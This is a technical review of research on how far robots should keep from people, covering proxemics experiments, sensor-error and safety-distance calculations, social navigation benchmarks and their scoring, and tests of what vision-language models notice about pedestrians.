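Newer experiments have tested how a robot's body and movement affect the distance people want from it. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a 1.18-metre humanoid walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second, with its arms in one of four positions, from hanging down to stretched straight ahead. Participants clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. In the smaller of two rooms, the average stopping distance was 62 centimetres with the arms down and 98 centimetres with them straight ahead.

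The outstretched hands were 45 centimetres in front of the robot's chest, but people stopped the robot only 36 centimetres earlier than when its arms were down. On average, they let its hands come nearer than they had let its chest. More cautious participants reacted more strongly. The distance that would have satisfied 80% of participants was 0.88 metres with the arms down and 1.47 metres with the arms outstretched, a difference of 59 centimetres. A planner that used 0.88 metres for every posture would intrude on many more people whenever the robot reached forward.

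These figures reflect more than people's preferences. Gao and colleagues measured the distance after the robot had stopped completely, so a half-second delay in clicking and braking would have brought it 20 centimetres closer than the person wanted. They did not measure the error of the robot's depth camera, which supplied the distances. Stopping distance also did not reflect some of the discomfort, since it did not differ detectably between the rooms even though 36 of the 41 participants felt more constrained by the robot in the narrower one.

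Distance had a much weaker effect with Ameca, a humanoid 1.87 metres tall with a realistic silicone face. In *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 19 people made small talk with it for three minutes at each of four distances. They rated their comfort at an average of 8.3 out of 10 at 2 metres and 7.6 at half a metre, but individual ratings ranged from 2 to 10. Everyone started at the greatest distance and moved closer, so growing familiarity may have hidden some discomfort. The researchers also trained a program to recognise comfort from eye movements and pupil size. It was right 67% of the time for people it had not been trained on, but they had to wear eye-tracking glasses.

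A robot's speed affects people's comfort, as does its distance. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, sent a wheeled robot at either 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second towards 32 people walking down a hallway. Comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.6 at the higher. It correlated most strongly with the shortest projected time to collision, meaning the time until robot and person would collide if both kept their current velocities. Minimum distance had the next strongest correlation, closely followed by speed.

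All the correlations were modest. A rule that predicted comfort whenever the robot stayed at least a metre away was right in 57% of trials. A score that combined six measurements was right in 66%, no better than always predicting comfort. The combined score did pick out uncomfortable people more often than chance, but Jafari and colleagues tested it on the same data they had used to build it.

Four-legged robots have received less attention. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xu and others, who concluded that people stay farther away from such a robot when it moves sideways or gazes at them.

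The object a robot carries can also change the distance people want. Oechsner and colleagues had a robot arm hand 48 people nine household objects, ranging from a sponge to a chef's knife, in a laboratory kitchen. Participants adjusted the arm's speed and stopping distance until they found the most comfortable combination. Both settings varied linearly with how dangerous people consider the object in a robot's hands. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which robots moved past people. At 60 centimetres, people preferred the slowest speed, 0.35 metres per second, but at every greater distance they preferred 0.8 metres per second. People found very slow robots uncomfortable because they had to wait for them.

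### What a robot's sensors can read

A robot that adapted to all these findings would need several kinds of information besides distance.

| What shifts the preferred distance | How a robot could find out |
|---|---|
| Direction of approach | Estimate which way the person's body is facing |
| Speed and time to collision | Read its own speed from its wheels or joints, and track the person's movement |
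| Arm posture | Read its own joint positions |
| Object carried | Recognise the object and know how dangerous people consider it |
| Its own gaze | Read the position of its head, though the effect depends on the person |
| Familiarity with robots | Ask, or remember earlier meetings |
| Culture | Know the country it is in, which says little about any one person |

A robot can measure its own state most reliably. It can estimate a person's position, movement and orientation with cameras or laser scanners, though these sometimes fail. Jafari and colleagues were missing the lateral distance for 13 of their 158 usable trials. Better cameras would not reveal a person's familiarity or culture, because these are facts about the person's past.

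A robot's gaze can also make some people want more room, so a robot that stares at someone to measure their distance accurately may increase the distance it has to keep. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a humanoid walked beside older people and tracked their distance. The researchers could have used its camera and standard person-detection software, but they judged that a robot constantly facing the person beside it looks unnatural, so they calculated the distance from a 3D point cloud instead.

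### A sensor error of 15 centimetres

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 1.2 metres away from someone, the outer edge of Hall's personal zone. Its readings have a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, a figure chosen for illustration. When the person is 1.1 metres away, the robot reads more than 1.2 metres if the error is above 0.1 metres:

P(reading > 1.2) = P(Z > 0.10 / 0.15) ≈ 0.25

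Here Z is the error in standard deviations. About a quarter of the time, then, the robot is too close and its reading puts it outside the boundary. (Simulators that score personal space usually know the true distance, so they can hide this problem.)

To miss only 1% of people standing exactly at the boundary, the robot has to treat any reading below this value as too close:

1.2 + 2.33 × 0.15 ≈ 1.55 metres

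The robot will then avoid many people who are already far enough away. It wrongly classifies someone at 1.5 metres as too close about 63% of the time, and the error rate falls to 1% only at about 1.9 metres. In the 3.2-metre-wide hallway that Jafari and colleagues used, the robot could not pass anyone walking down the middle.

Averaging several readings helps if their errors are independent. Nine readings would reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 metres and the threshold to about 1.32 metres. But the camera in the hallway experiment takes 15 readings per second, so collecting nine takes about half a second. If a robot and a pedestrian are each walking towards the other at 1.4 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by about 1.5 metres in that time. Averaging also doesn't reduce a constant error, such as the error from measuring from the robot's chest when its arm is stretched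 out.

Choosing a 1% miss rate is a value judgement. A designer who accepted 10% could lower the threshold to 1.39 metres, and the robot would intrude more often but make fewer needless detours. An onlooker who sees the robot come too close cannot tell whether its sensor was worse than the designer believed or the designer had accepted more intrusions. A record of the robot's readings would narrow down the cause. If the robot recorded 1.6 metres when the person was at 1.1, it made a perception error. If it recorded 1.1 and kept approaching, something other than perception was at fault, perhaps its values or its brakes.

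Even with a perfect distance sensor, a robot would not know how much distance a particular person wants. The standard errors that Gao and colleagues report imply that stopping distances for a single arm posture had a standard deviation of nearly half a metre. If a robot uses the average to judge whether it is too close to someone, differences between people alone give that judgment an error with a standard deviation of about 0.48 metres. Sensor error raises this only to 0.50 metres. Part of the 0.48 metres is measurement error from the experiment, but most of it probably reflects what people wanted.

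### The distance that prevents injury

Engineers calculate a safe distance in a different way. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016 for industrial robots working alongside people, defines a protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot has to stop before they can touch. The formula is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

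- S_h is the distance the person could cover while the robot reacts and brakes. If the system does not measure the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 metres per second towards the robot.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or another part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
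- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position, as the sensor measures it.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds. A person could walk 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds, while the robot would travel 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 during it. If C is 0.20 metres, Z_r is 0.02 and Z_d is 0.35, as in the previous example, the total is 1.46 metres. Nearly a quarter of that is due to uncertainty about the person's exact position. A real safety case would probably need a miss rate far below 1%, which would require a larger margin or a better sensor.

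The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's requirements for collaborative work into its second part, making them part of a full standard. Gao and colleagues note that these documents cover industrial settings and do not define a socially acceptable distance for humanoids in public places. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that, even on physical safety, key standards lag behind the technology.

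A robot that keeps a safe distance may still be rude. Pepper was unlikely to hurt anyone at 0.35 metres per second, but people disliked having it pass half a metre behind them. ISO/TS 15066 allows contact if the robot limits its force and pressure enough, so a safe distance can be zero. People may also feel comfortable at an unsafe distance, as when a worker stands one metre from a fast industrial arm that needs two metres to stop safely.

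Uncertainty also affects the two distances differently. To prevent injury, an engineer can add a margin for every doubt, though the robot will then be somewhat slower and need more floor space. With manners, too much distance can also be a mistake. A robot that stays two metres away cannot hand anyone a cup, and in Hall's account people feel uncomfortable whenever the distance doesn't suit the interaction, including when a conversation partner stands too far off.

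### From the laboratory to daily life

Participants in these experiments had little to do except pay attention to the robot. Neggers and colleagues asked participants to stand on marked footprints and keep their shoulders straight. The researchers suspect that someone busy with another task might not notice a robot passing behind them and might be more startled by one that suddenly appeared in front. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, people could respond only by clicking a mouse, whereas at home they might step back, turn aside or tell the robot to go away. Participants in that study, the hallway study and the Ameca study were young, with average ages of about 25 or 26.

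Most of the experiments lasted a single short session, so they cannot show how preferences change when someone lives with a robot. *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study* followed people over repeated sessions and found signs that changes in distance were associated with the robot's malfunctions. If so, the right distance depends partly on how the robot has behaved with that person before. Two participants left early because the repeated procedure bored them, which suggests that daily life is hard to study under controlled conditions.

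*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a less controlled study. For five days, a hidden operator drove a rubbish-bin robot around a university café and made 106 approaches to customers, sometimes from behind or in the middle of a conversation. People glanced at the robot most often when it was about 1.2 metres away, close to Hall's boundary between the personal and social zones. These glances show that people noticed the robot, but not whether they felt it was too close.

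Other customers carried on with what they were doing. Some hadn't noticed the robot, while others at the same distance were responding to it by deliberately ignoring it so that it would leave.

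## Navigation benchmarks and what they let the robot see

Most comparisons of social navigation methods, which steer a robot to its destination among people, run in simulators and report a few standard scores. Researchers use simulators because the software sets every position, so they can measure exactly how far the robot is from every person, which nobody could do at the café. They can also repeat the same crowded room thousands of times.

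### How benchmarks score a robot

The *success rate* is the share of runs, or episodes, in which the robot reaches its goal within a time limit. The *human collision rate* is the share in which it hits at least one person. *Success weighted by path length* (SPL) also takes account of detours:

SPL = (1/N) · Σᵢ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeded in episode i and 0 if it failed, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches the goal after travelling 12 metres when 10 would have been enough scores 0.83 for that episode, whether it travelled the extra 2 metres to go around people who were talking or because it got lost.

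*Personal space compliance* (PSC) is the share of time steps in which the robot is far enough from everyone:

PSC = (1/T) · Σₜ 1[dₜ > 1.0 m]

T is the number of steps, dₜ is the distance between the centres of the robot and the nearest person, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. *From Cognition to Precognition* (Gong, Hu et al., 2024) sets the threshold at 1.0 metre for simulated people with a radius of 0.3 metres and a robot with a radius of 0.25 metres, which touch when dₜ is 0.55 metres. The robot can therefore come within about 0.45 metres of someone's body, the edge of Hall's intimate zone, and keep a perfect score.

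*SONG* (2026), a photorealistic simulator, uses a different PSC threshold of 0.5 metres, so PSC figures from different benchmarks are not comparable. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for real service robots, reports the share of time the robot spends in each of Hall's four zones, which preserves more of the information.

PSC also includes the time when nobody is near the robot in its average, which narrows the differences between scores. A robot that stayed in an empty corner would score 100%. When Gong and colleagues compared four methods on one benchmark, PSC ranged only from 90% to 93%, while collision rates ranged from 34% to 54%. The method with the highest PSC reached its goal in just 20% of episodes.

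PSC does not register interrupted conversations, either, since a robot that passes midway between two people standing ten feet apart is 1.5 metres from each. (Question tests such as SocialNav-SUB address social facts of this kind more directly.)

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), by Anthony Francis and colleagues, sets out eight principles for robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility (making intentions clear), politeness, social competence, understanding of other agents, proactivity and responsiveness to context. Francis and colleagues note that task success is often easy to measure but adherence to the principles is not. Personal space compliance (PSC) is at best a partial measure of comfort.

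### Two robots with the same score

Suppose a robot crosses a room along a straight 10-metre line, and a simulator checks its position every 10 centimetres. A person stands 0.6 metres to one side of the line. The robot is within 1.0 metre of that person from 0.8 metres before the closest point until 0.8 metres after it, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. That stretch covers about 16 of the 100 checks, so the robot's PSC is 84%. It reaches the goal by the shortest path without touching anyone, so its other scores are perfect.

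A robot might take this path because its camera missed the person, or because it detected the person but gave their comfort no weight. The scores would be the same in both cases. If the simulator supplied the person's position, a robot that had missed the person would bend its path by about 40 centimetres, adding only 3 centimetres to its journey. A robot that gave comfort no weight would take the same path as before.

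| PSC | Own camera | True position supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that misses the person | 84% | 100% |
| Robot that disregards the person | 84% | 84% |

Gong and colleagues got a similar result when they tested A*, which plans a fixed route and does not react to people, and ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), which received everyone's exact position and velocity and kept adjusting its course. A* had a PSC of 90.56% and ORCA had 90.55%. Their collision rates differed a little more, at 53.5% and 47.5%.

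### What the robot receives

If a simulator gives a robot everyone's exact position, the robot cannot fail to detect anyone, so its norm violations must have some other cause. The usual form of CrowdNav, a widely used simulator, represents people as circles on a flat floor and gives the robot their positions and velocities. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) extends CrowdNav with a 5-metre sensing range, people who block the robot's view of others, and pedestrians who ignore the robot.

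Several newer simulators can produce camera images. *LISN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SocNavBench as a set of photorealistic scenarios based on data from real pedestrians, and HuNavSim as a simulator with many models of human behaviour. Researchers connect their own robot to HuNavSim, so they decide whether the robot receives people's exact positions or has to find people with simulated sensors.

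Habitat 3.0 simulates realistic indoor scenes with animated people. Gong and colleagues used it to build two benchmarks, Social-HM3D with 844 scenes and Social-MP3D with 72. Each scene has up to six people, who walk between goals, rest and avoid one another. The robot receives the location of its goal and depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance. It has no map, and must work out from the images where people are. Only the ORCA method received people's exact positions.

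Exact positions can still help a robot during training. Falcon, Gong and colleagues' method, learned to estimate from its own input how many people were present, where they were and where they would go, using correct answers from the simulator. Adding any one of these estimation tasks raised the success rate from 41% to between 51% and 54%. PSC fell by between 0.3 and 1.4 percentage points, so a robot can become much better at getting past people without its PSC improving.

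Chen and colleagues built LISN-Bench on Arena 3.0, a simulator in which people keep moving while the robot decides what to do. The robot receives colour images, laser scans and an instruction such as "Stay in public areas and keep away from wards and patients". To succeed, it must complete the task and respect the restrictions.

| Benchmark | What the robot receives |
|---|---|
| CrowdNav | Exact positions and velocities |
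| CrowdNav with limited sensing | Positions of people who are in range and in view |
| SocNavBench | Exact positions or simulated camera images |
| HuNavSim | Whatever the researchers connect |
| Habitat 3.0 | Camera or depth images, plus anything the task designer adds |
| Social-HM3D and Social-MP3D | Depth images and the location of the goal |
| LISN-Bench | Colour images, laser scans and a written instruction |

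A test on a real robot may also bypass perception. In *Human-Aware Navigation Planner for Diverse Human-Robot Contexts* (2021), the robot Pepper drove among real people in a laboratory, but a motion-capture system tracked them and sent Pepper their positions and velocities ten times a second.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, July 2026) introduced HUMA, a system that uses Falcon's fast learned policy most of the time and switches to a VLM when someone comes close. Its success rate was 62% on Social-HM3D and 70% on Social-MP3D, compared with 59% and 52% for the best earlier methods. It also had fewer collisions. Although the abstract describes a significant reduction in personal space violations, HUMA's PSC was about the same as ORCA's on Social-HM3D (92.3% and 92.2%) and lower on Social-MP3D (93.0% and 94.0%).

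HUMA's input includes the distance to the nearest person, which is also the quantity used to calculate PSC. Ahmadi and colleagues do not describe a detector that measures this distance in the simulator, and on their real robot they obtained it from motion capture. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a robot could detect by itself that someone is close.

The simulator also froze everyone while the VLM chose its actions, which took about 2.4 seconds. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second would cover nearly 3 metres in that time. With more realistic timing, success on Social-HM3D fell to 57% and collisions rose from 34% to 40%, both slightly worse than the best earlier method. HUMA's success rates on this benchmark are all multiples of 1/174, which suggests 174 test episodes. If so, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, and the small lead and the small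 deficit could both be due to chance.

Delay mattered more in LISN-Bench, where one task is to follow a doctor through a hospital. Chen and colleagues tested two systems that wait for a VLM to choose each movement. One took 9.1 seconds per decision and the other 1.8, and both lost sight of the doctor and failed every time. The VLM in Chen and colleagues' own system also takes about 7 seconds, but it only labels people and areas on a map and sets the planner's priorities. A separate controller steers the robot, taking about 5 milliseconds per step, and this system succeeded every time. Even when a VLM interprets an image correctly, the robot may act on a false description of the scene because the doctor has since moved.

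In another task, the robot had to reach a forklift without entering areas marked by yellow lines. The new system succeeded in 67% of runs and the other two in 17% and 0%. Chen and colleagues credit extra perception tools, including a program that finds the outline of anything named in words. But the systems also steer differently, so the comparison does not establish how much of the improvement came from perception. (The paper's smoothness scores are harder still to interpret, because its definition makes lower values smoother and its results treat higher values as better.)

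*HUMAIN* (Song, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's body language helps a robot plan. Its method, which is unrelated to HUMA, first gives a "teacher" model camera images and estimates of the positions of people's joints. A smaller "student" model then learns to imitate the teacher from images alone. The student's planned paths were on average 0.578 metres from those a human operator had driven in the same situations, compared with 0.753 metres for the best competing method.

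When the teacher had no information about joints, the student's error was 0.585 metres, so body language changed the error by 7 millimetres. Much of HUMAIN's advantage at the end of the path probably came from receiving the goal as coordinates, whereas three of the four competitors received a picture of it. The score also treats the operator's path as correct. A path half a metre from it could pass a pedestrian at a more comfortable distance or run into them.

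These papers use different tests, and *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) identifies the lack of standard evaluation protocols as a problem across the field. A 2025 review by Alyassi and colleagues at least compares learning-based methods on a common scale.

### Changing only what the robot perceives

The most direct way to measure perception errors is to run one planner twice, first with true positions and then with the robot's own detections, and compare the violations:

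violations due to perception = PSC with true positions − PSC with own detections

The planner has the same norms, weights and motors in both runs, so any systematic difference must come from its information. A third run, with true positions only for people in view, would separate the effect of detector misses from the effect of people being out of view. As in the living-room example, the result would apply only to that planner's current weights. Francis and colleagues recommend ablation studies like this one, in which researchers change one component of a system at a time.

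Few researchers have run this experiment for personal space, but Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022) came close in *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, which simulated a crowd of six people. With a complete view, ORCA reached the goal without a collision in 70% of episodes and collided in the other 30%. When it could detect only people who were within 3 metres and not hidden behind someone else, success fell to 44% and collisions rose to 56%. The limited view therefore added 26 percentage points to the collision rate. The 30% collision rate with a complete view had a different cause, probably that ORCA is designed for crowds in which everyone moves to avoid collisions, and these simulated people ignored the robot.

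Mun and colleagues also compared learned policies with full and limited views. In the simplest version, the limited view reduced the success rate from 83% to 79% and raised a measure of discomfort from 0.01 to 0.02. However, they trained a separate policy for each view, so the policies may have differed in caution as well as in what they could see. Their own method infers hidden people from the behaviour of visible ones, who may slow down or swerve for someone the robot cannot see. It succeeded in 91% of episodes with the limited view.

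*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) isolated perception more cleanly, though without a moving robot. Taiwo and Ekechi took video of real pedestrians in two public places and imagined stationary robots at many points on the ground. Each robot had to stop if someone came within half a metre. This rule is correct by definition when applied to the annotated positions, but when applied to positions estimated from the video, it missed 57% of close approaches in one scene and 78% in the other.

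Most of these failures were missed detections, in which the robot had no estimate of the person's position. In the first scene, missed detections accounted for 33 of the 57 percentage points, and wrong estimates accounted for the other 24. In the second, the figures were 64 and 13. The cameras looked down on the scenes, an angle that does not suit the detector, so a robot's own camera might do much better.

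Taiwo and Ekechi also tried a cruder rule, which considers only how far to the side a person is and ignores depth. With true positions it never missed anyone, but about four in five stops were unnecessary. With estimated positions in the first scene, it missed 38.8% of close approaches, fewer than the better rule's 56.7%, because it stopped so often. They used the Shapley value to divide the 38.8% between perception and the rule:

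perception: (56.7 + 38.8) / 2 ≈ 47.8 points

rule: (38.8 − 56.7) / 2 ≈ −8.9 points

Perception's share is larger than the total because the cruder rule hides some perception errors. An engineer who looked only at the miss rate could conclude that the rule had improved the robot's perception.

The largest published difference in personal-space violations comes from *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated robot moved through crowds of 4, 8 or 16 pedestrians. In one mode, the planner gave each person a personal space of up to 1.5 metres to the side and 2.25 metres in front. In the other, it had people's positions but treated them as ordinary obstacles. The robot spent 2.1% of its time in someone's personal space in the first mode and 22.8% in the second. In the densest crowds, the figures were 3.0%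 and 33.6%.

The comparison somewhat favours the first mode, because its planner avoided the same zones that the researchers used for scoring. The pedestrians' paths also differed between the modes. More importantly, the robot would behave as it did in the second mode if its detector mistook people for pillars, or if its designer thought people needed no more room than pillars. The tenfold difference is therefore the combined effect of recognising people and giving them more room.

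Two other papers consider people the robot has not detected. *NavG* (2025) describes a robot whose detector missed a pedestrian beside a wall. Its laser scanner still picked up a round shape there, so the planner had evidence of an obstacle. That may be enough to prevent a collision, but Febbraro and colleagues' results suggest that avoiding a shape is a poor substitute for recognising a person. In *Watch out! There may be a Human* (2022), the planner looks for places where someone could be hidden, such as round a corner, and keeps the robot farther from them. It detected such places with 77% accuracy in 200 trials.

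### The freezing robot problem

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*. If a planner tries to avoid everywhere a person might be, a dense enough crowd leads it to classify every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive movements, although a workable path usually exists.

The planner by Febbraro and colleagues illustrates how this can happen. It records how wrong its recent predictions were and uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often an error can be large:

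P(|error| ≥ d) ≤ M / d²

Here M is the mean squared error. To keep this probability below ε, the planner adds a safety margin of d = √(M/ε). With ε at 0.05, the margin is about 4.5 times the root mean squared error.

Suppose two people leave a gap of 2 metres and the robot is half a metre wide. If the typical error is 0.1 metres, the margins take 0.45 metres from each side and the robot fits through. If the error is 0.2 metres, they take 0.89 metres from each side, leaving only 0.21 metres, so the robot has no acceptable path. Errors can easily be larger. In one scene that Taiwo and Ekechi studied, predictions from video were wrong by 0.64 metres after 0.4 seconds and 1.46 metres after 2 seconds.

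Febbraro and colleagues avoid the worst of this by letting the planner shrink its margins at a penalty. In 300 simulated runs past a moving cube, the margins reduced runs with contact from 30 to 4 and added an average of 0.68 seconds to the journey. The robot never froze for as long as five seconds. It reached its goal in all 300 runs with or without the margins, so the success rate did not reflect the contacts. But a single cube leaves the robot plenty of room. When the imagined robots in Taiwo and Ekechi's first scene allowed for two standard deviations of error, they missed 15% of dangers instead of 41%, but spent 12% of the time stopped for no reason instead of 1%.

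Better sensors may not keep a robot from freezing in a dense crowd. Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. Even a planner that predicted each person's path perfectly could fail to find a gap if it assumed that nobody would change course for it. People get through crowds by making room for each other. So a frozen robot may have detected everyone correctly but lack information about how people respond to it.

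They addressed this by predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so that the planner accounts for some cooperation. With two colleagues, they later tested this in 488 runs among real crowds and published the results in 2015. At close to 0.8 people per square metre, the best version performed about as well as a human steering the robot. A planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

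Researchers still cite both the problem and the remedy. Mun and colleagues accept that people are generally cooperative, and argue that keeping a large distance in a dense crowd is not always desirable. Song and colleagues tested a planner that predicted people's paths and put a keep-out zone around each prediction, with a larger zone where the prediction was less certain. The zones left the robot so few options that it steered abruptly and swung from side to side, and this planner had the largest errors of the five methods. A robot can also give way, as Pepper did in the 2021 experiment when it backed off and moved to one side after someone blocked a corridor.

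Many benchmarks cannot test a robot that relies on people's cooperation. Mun and colleagues made their simulated people ignore the robot so that it could not drive straight ahead and leave them to do all the avoiding. The people in Social-HM3D do not yield either. A robot that expected them to step aside, as real people might, would collide with them and score lower than one that stood still.

### What simulated pedestrians cannot show

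Simulated pedestrians follow rules that a programmer chose. Because they feel no discomfort, benchmark designers have to assume in advance which distances are acceptable, usually with one threshold for everyone. The benchmark cannot show that a particular person wanted more room or that a robot approaching from behind startled someone. Simulated pedestrians step aside because a rule requires it, which is no evidence that real people would do the same or would not mind.

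Recordings of real pedestrians solve only part of this problem. The people in Taiwo and Ekechi's videos moved naturally, but no robot was there, so the recordings don't show how people react to one.

The images are artificial too. Ahmadi and colleagues trained their VLM on real photographs and found that the difference between those photographs and the simulator's images limited its performance. When an image was almost black, the model sometimes described things that were not there. The graphics may therefore cause some perception errors in a simulator, and a robot that detects every simulated person may still miss real ones.

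Francis and colleagues recommend that most benchmarks combine ablation studies, which may have to be run in simulation, with real-world tests of how people react to robots. Researchers can ask people to rate a robot's behaviour and observe how people's own behaviour changes under different navigation methods. If pedestrians walk more slowly or take longer routes around one robot than another, they are doing more of the avoiding, even if both robots have the same PSC.

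## Question tests of what vision-language models notice about people

A robot's path past two people often reveals little about how its model interpreted them. Researchers can test that interpretation more directly by showing a VLM the scene and asking, for example, whether the two people are talking or whether one of them is in the robot's way. Nothing moves in such a test, so slow decisions and bad steering cannot affect the score. Asking separately about the facts and about how they should affect the robot's behaviour should also help distinguish perception errors from other errors.

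### Crowds on a university campus

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang et al., 2025) uses 60 scenes from recordings of robots that people steered by remote control around a university campus. The researchers favoured scenes with large crowds, pedestrians close to the robot and a lot of sideways movement. Each scene consists of ten images covering 2.5 seconds, with an average of 6.65 pedestrians per scene. A tracking program estimated where the pedestrians were, and the researchers marked each one with a numbered, coloured circle in the camera image and on an overhead map of the scene.

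The test has 4,968 multiple-choice questions of three kinds. Spatial questions ask, for example, whether person 2 is ahead of the robot, behind it, to its left or to its right. One motion question asks whether person 2 ends up closer to the robot than at the start. Social questions ask whether person 2 affects the robot's movement, and whether the robot is avoiding, overtaking, following, yielding to or not considering them.

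Many of these questions are matters of judgement, so Munje and colleagues also put them to 153 people, with at least five answering for each scene. They scored a model by its probability of agreement with those people:

PA = (1/N) · Σ_q (share of people who gave the model's answer to question q)

N is the number of questions. When four out of five people say that person 2 is not in the way, a model scores 0.8 on that question if it agrees with them and 0.2 if it agrees with the fifth person. Because people disagree, the highest possible overall score is not 1 but 0.74, which a model gets by choosing the most popular answer every time.

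| | Spatial | Motion | Social | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular human answer | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Rule-based program | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Average person | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LLaVa-Next-Video | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

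The best of the five VLMs, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with people slightly more often than the average person did, but it scored below a simple rule-based program that contains no VLM. The program takes the pedestrians' estimated coordinates and draws one line from the robot to its goal and another along the pedestrian's path. If the lines cross, the program answers that the robot is affected by the pedestrian and should avoid them.

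The models received the same position estimates, but as circles on a picture of a map. GPT-4o relied on the map more than Gemini 2.0 did. When Munje and colleagues removed it, GPT-4o's scores fell by 0.05 to 0.07 in every category, while Gemini 2.0's hardly changed.

Having coordinates did not help the program much with the spatial questions. It scored 0.49 on where a pedestrian was at the start of the scene, less than GPT-4o's 0.54, because coordinates do not determine where "ahead" ends and "to the left" begins. People disagreed about this too, and the most popular answer to that question scored only 0.64. The program's lead over the best model was largest on the social questions, which make up more than half of the test, even though its social rules are very crude.

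A likely reason is that most pedestrians in a crowd have no effect on the robot's route, so "no" is usually the popular answer. The results for LLaVa-Next-Video, the weakest model, support this. Its answers matched people's only 5% of the time on where a pedestrian was at the start, but 79% of the time on whether that pedestrian should affect the robot's movement after the end of the scene, the same rate as the rule-based program. Given how rarely it located pedestrians correctly, its answers to the second question were probably not based on whether they were out of the way.

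The models also differed in how readily they treated a pedestrian as relevant. When asked what the robot was doing about each person, o4-mini chose "not considering" 84% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 35% of the time and "avoiding" 54% of the time, and in about half of the cases where it chose "avoiding", none of the human respondents had. Connecting the robot's behaviour with people who have no bearing on it is the opposite of a relevance error as defined here. A robot that did this while moving might make many needless detours.

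### Social questions and spatial questions

Munje and colleagues also report a version of the score that divides the agreement on each question by the share of people who gave the most popular answer, so that answer always scores 1. On this version, the best model scored 0.87 on social questions and 0.79 on spatial ones. They suggest that VLMs are somewhat better at interpreting social cues than spatial relationships.

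That may be true, but the popularity of "no" and "not considering" would produce the same pattern. The models also benefited from answering the spatial questions first, because they received those answers as notes for the later questions. Without the notes, GPT-4o's social score fell from 0.47 to 0.35 and Gemini 2.0's from 0.63 to 0.58, while both models' spatial scores rose slightly. So some of the apparent social understanding may be reasoning from positions, which the models do better when they have written the positions down.

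In another experiment, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.0's own notes with the most popular human answers to the spatial and motion questions. The model's agreement rose on all seven social questions, from an average of 0.63 to about 0.70, close to the program's 0.71. The improvement came from better facts about the scene, since the model's grasp of social behaviour had not changed.

One of the supplied facts was whether the pedestrian's path was in the robot's way, and the rule-based program's results show that this fact alone is almost enough to answer the social questions. Agreement rose the most on whether the pedestrian affected the robot, from 0.64 to 0.78. Munje and colleagues checked for this problem in a further experiment and found smaller gains, though still on every question. Perception therefore seems to account for part of the model's shortfall on social questions, but how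 much depends on which facts count as perception.

The scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, because all five models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers expected the larger versions of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 to do better. The scenes all come from a single campus. The questions are about how people move and affect one another, so the test does not measure whether a model can recognise a conversation.

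### From answers to a choice of route

A smaller experiment tested whether better answers lead to better choices. Munje and colleagues drew several possible next positions, or waypoints, on the image and asked three models to choose one that made progress towards the goal while being considerate of the people in the scene. They counted a choice as correct if it matched where the human operator had driven the robot. In some versions, they also told the models in the prompt whether each pedestrian was in the way and what the robot should do about them.

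| Source of the added statements | o4-mini | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 37% | 34% |
| Random answers | 31% | 35% | 32% |
| The model's own answers | 39% | 41% | 37% |
| Most popular human answers | 46% | 47% | 42% |

The human answers raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 10 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 57 scenes repeated five times, which would make the gain about four to six scenes. Even with this help, every model chose a different waypoint than the operator did more than half the time. Some of those choices may have been polite too, because there is often more than one good way past a group of people.

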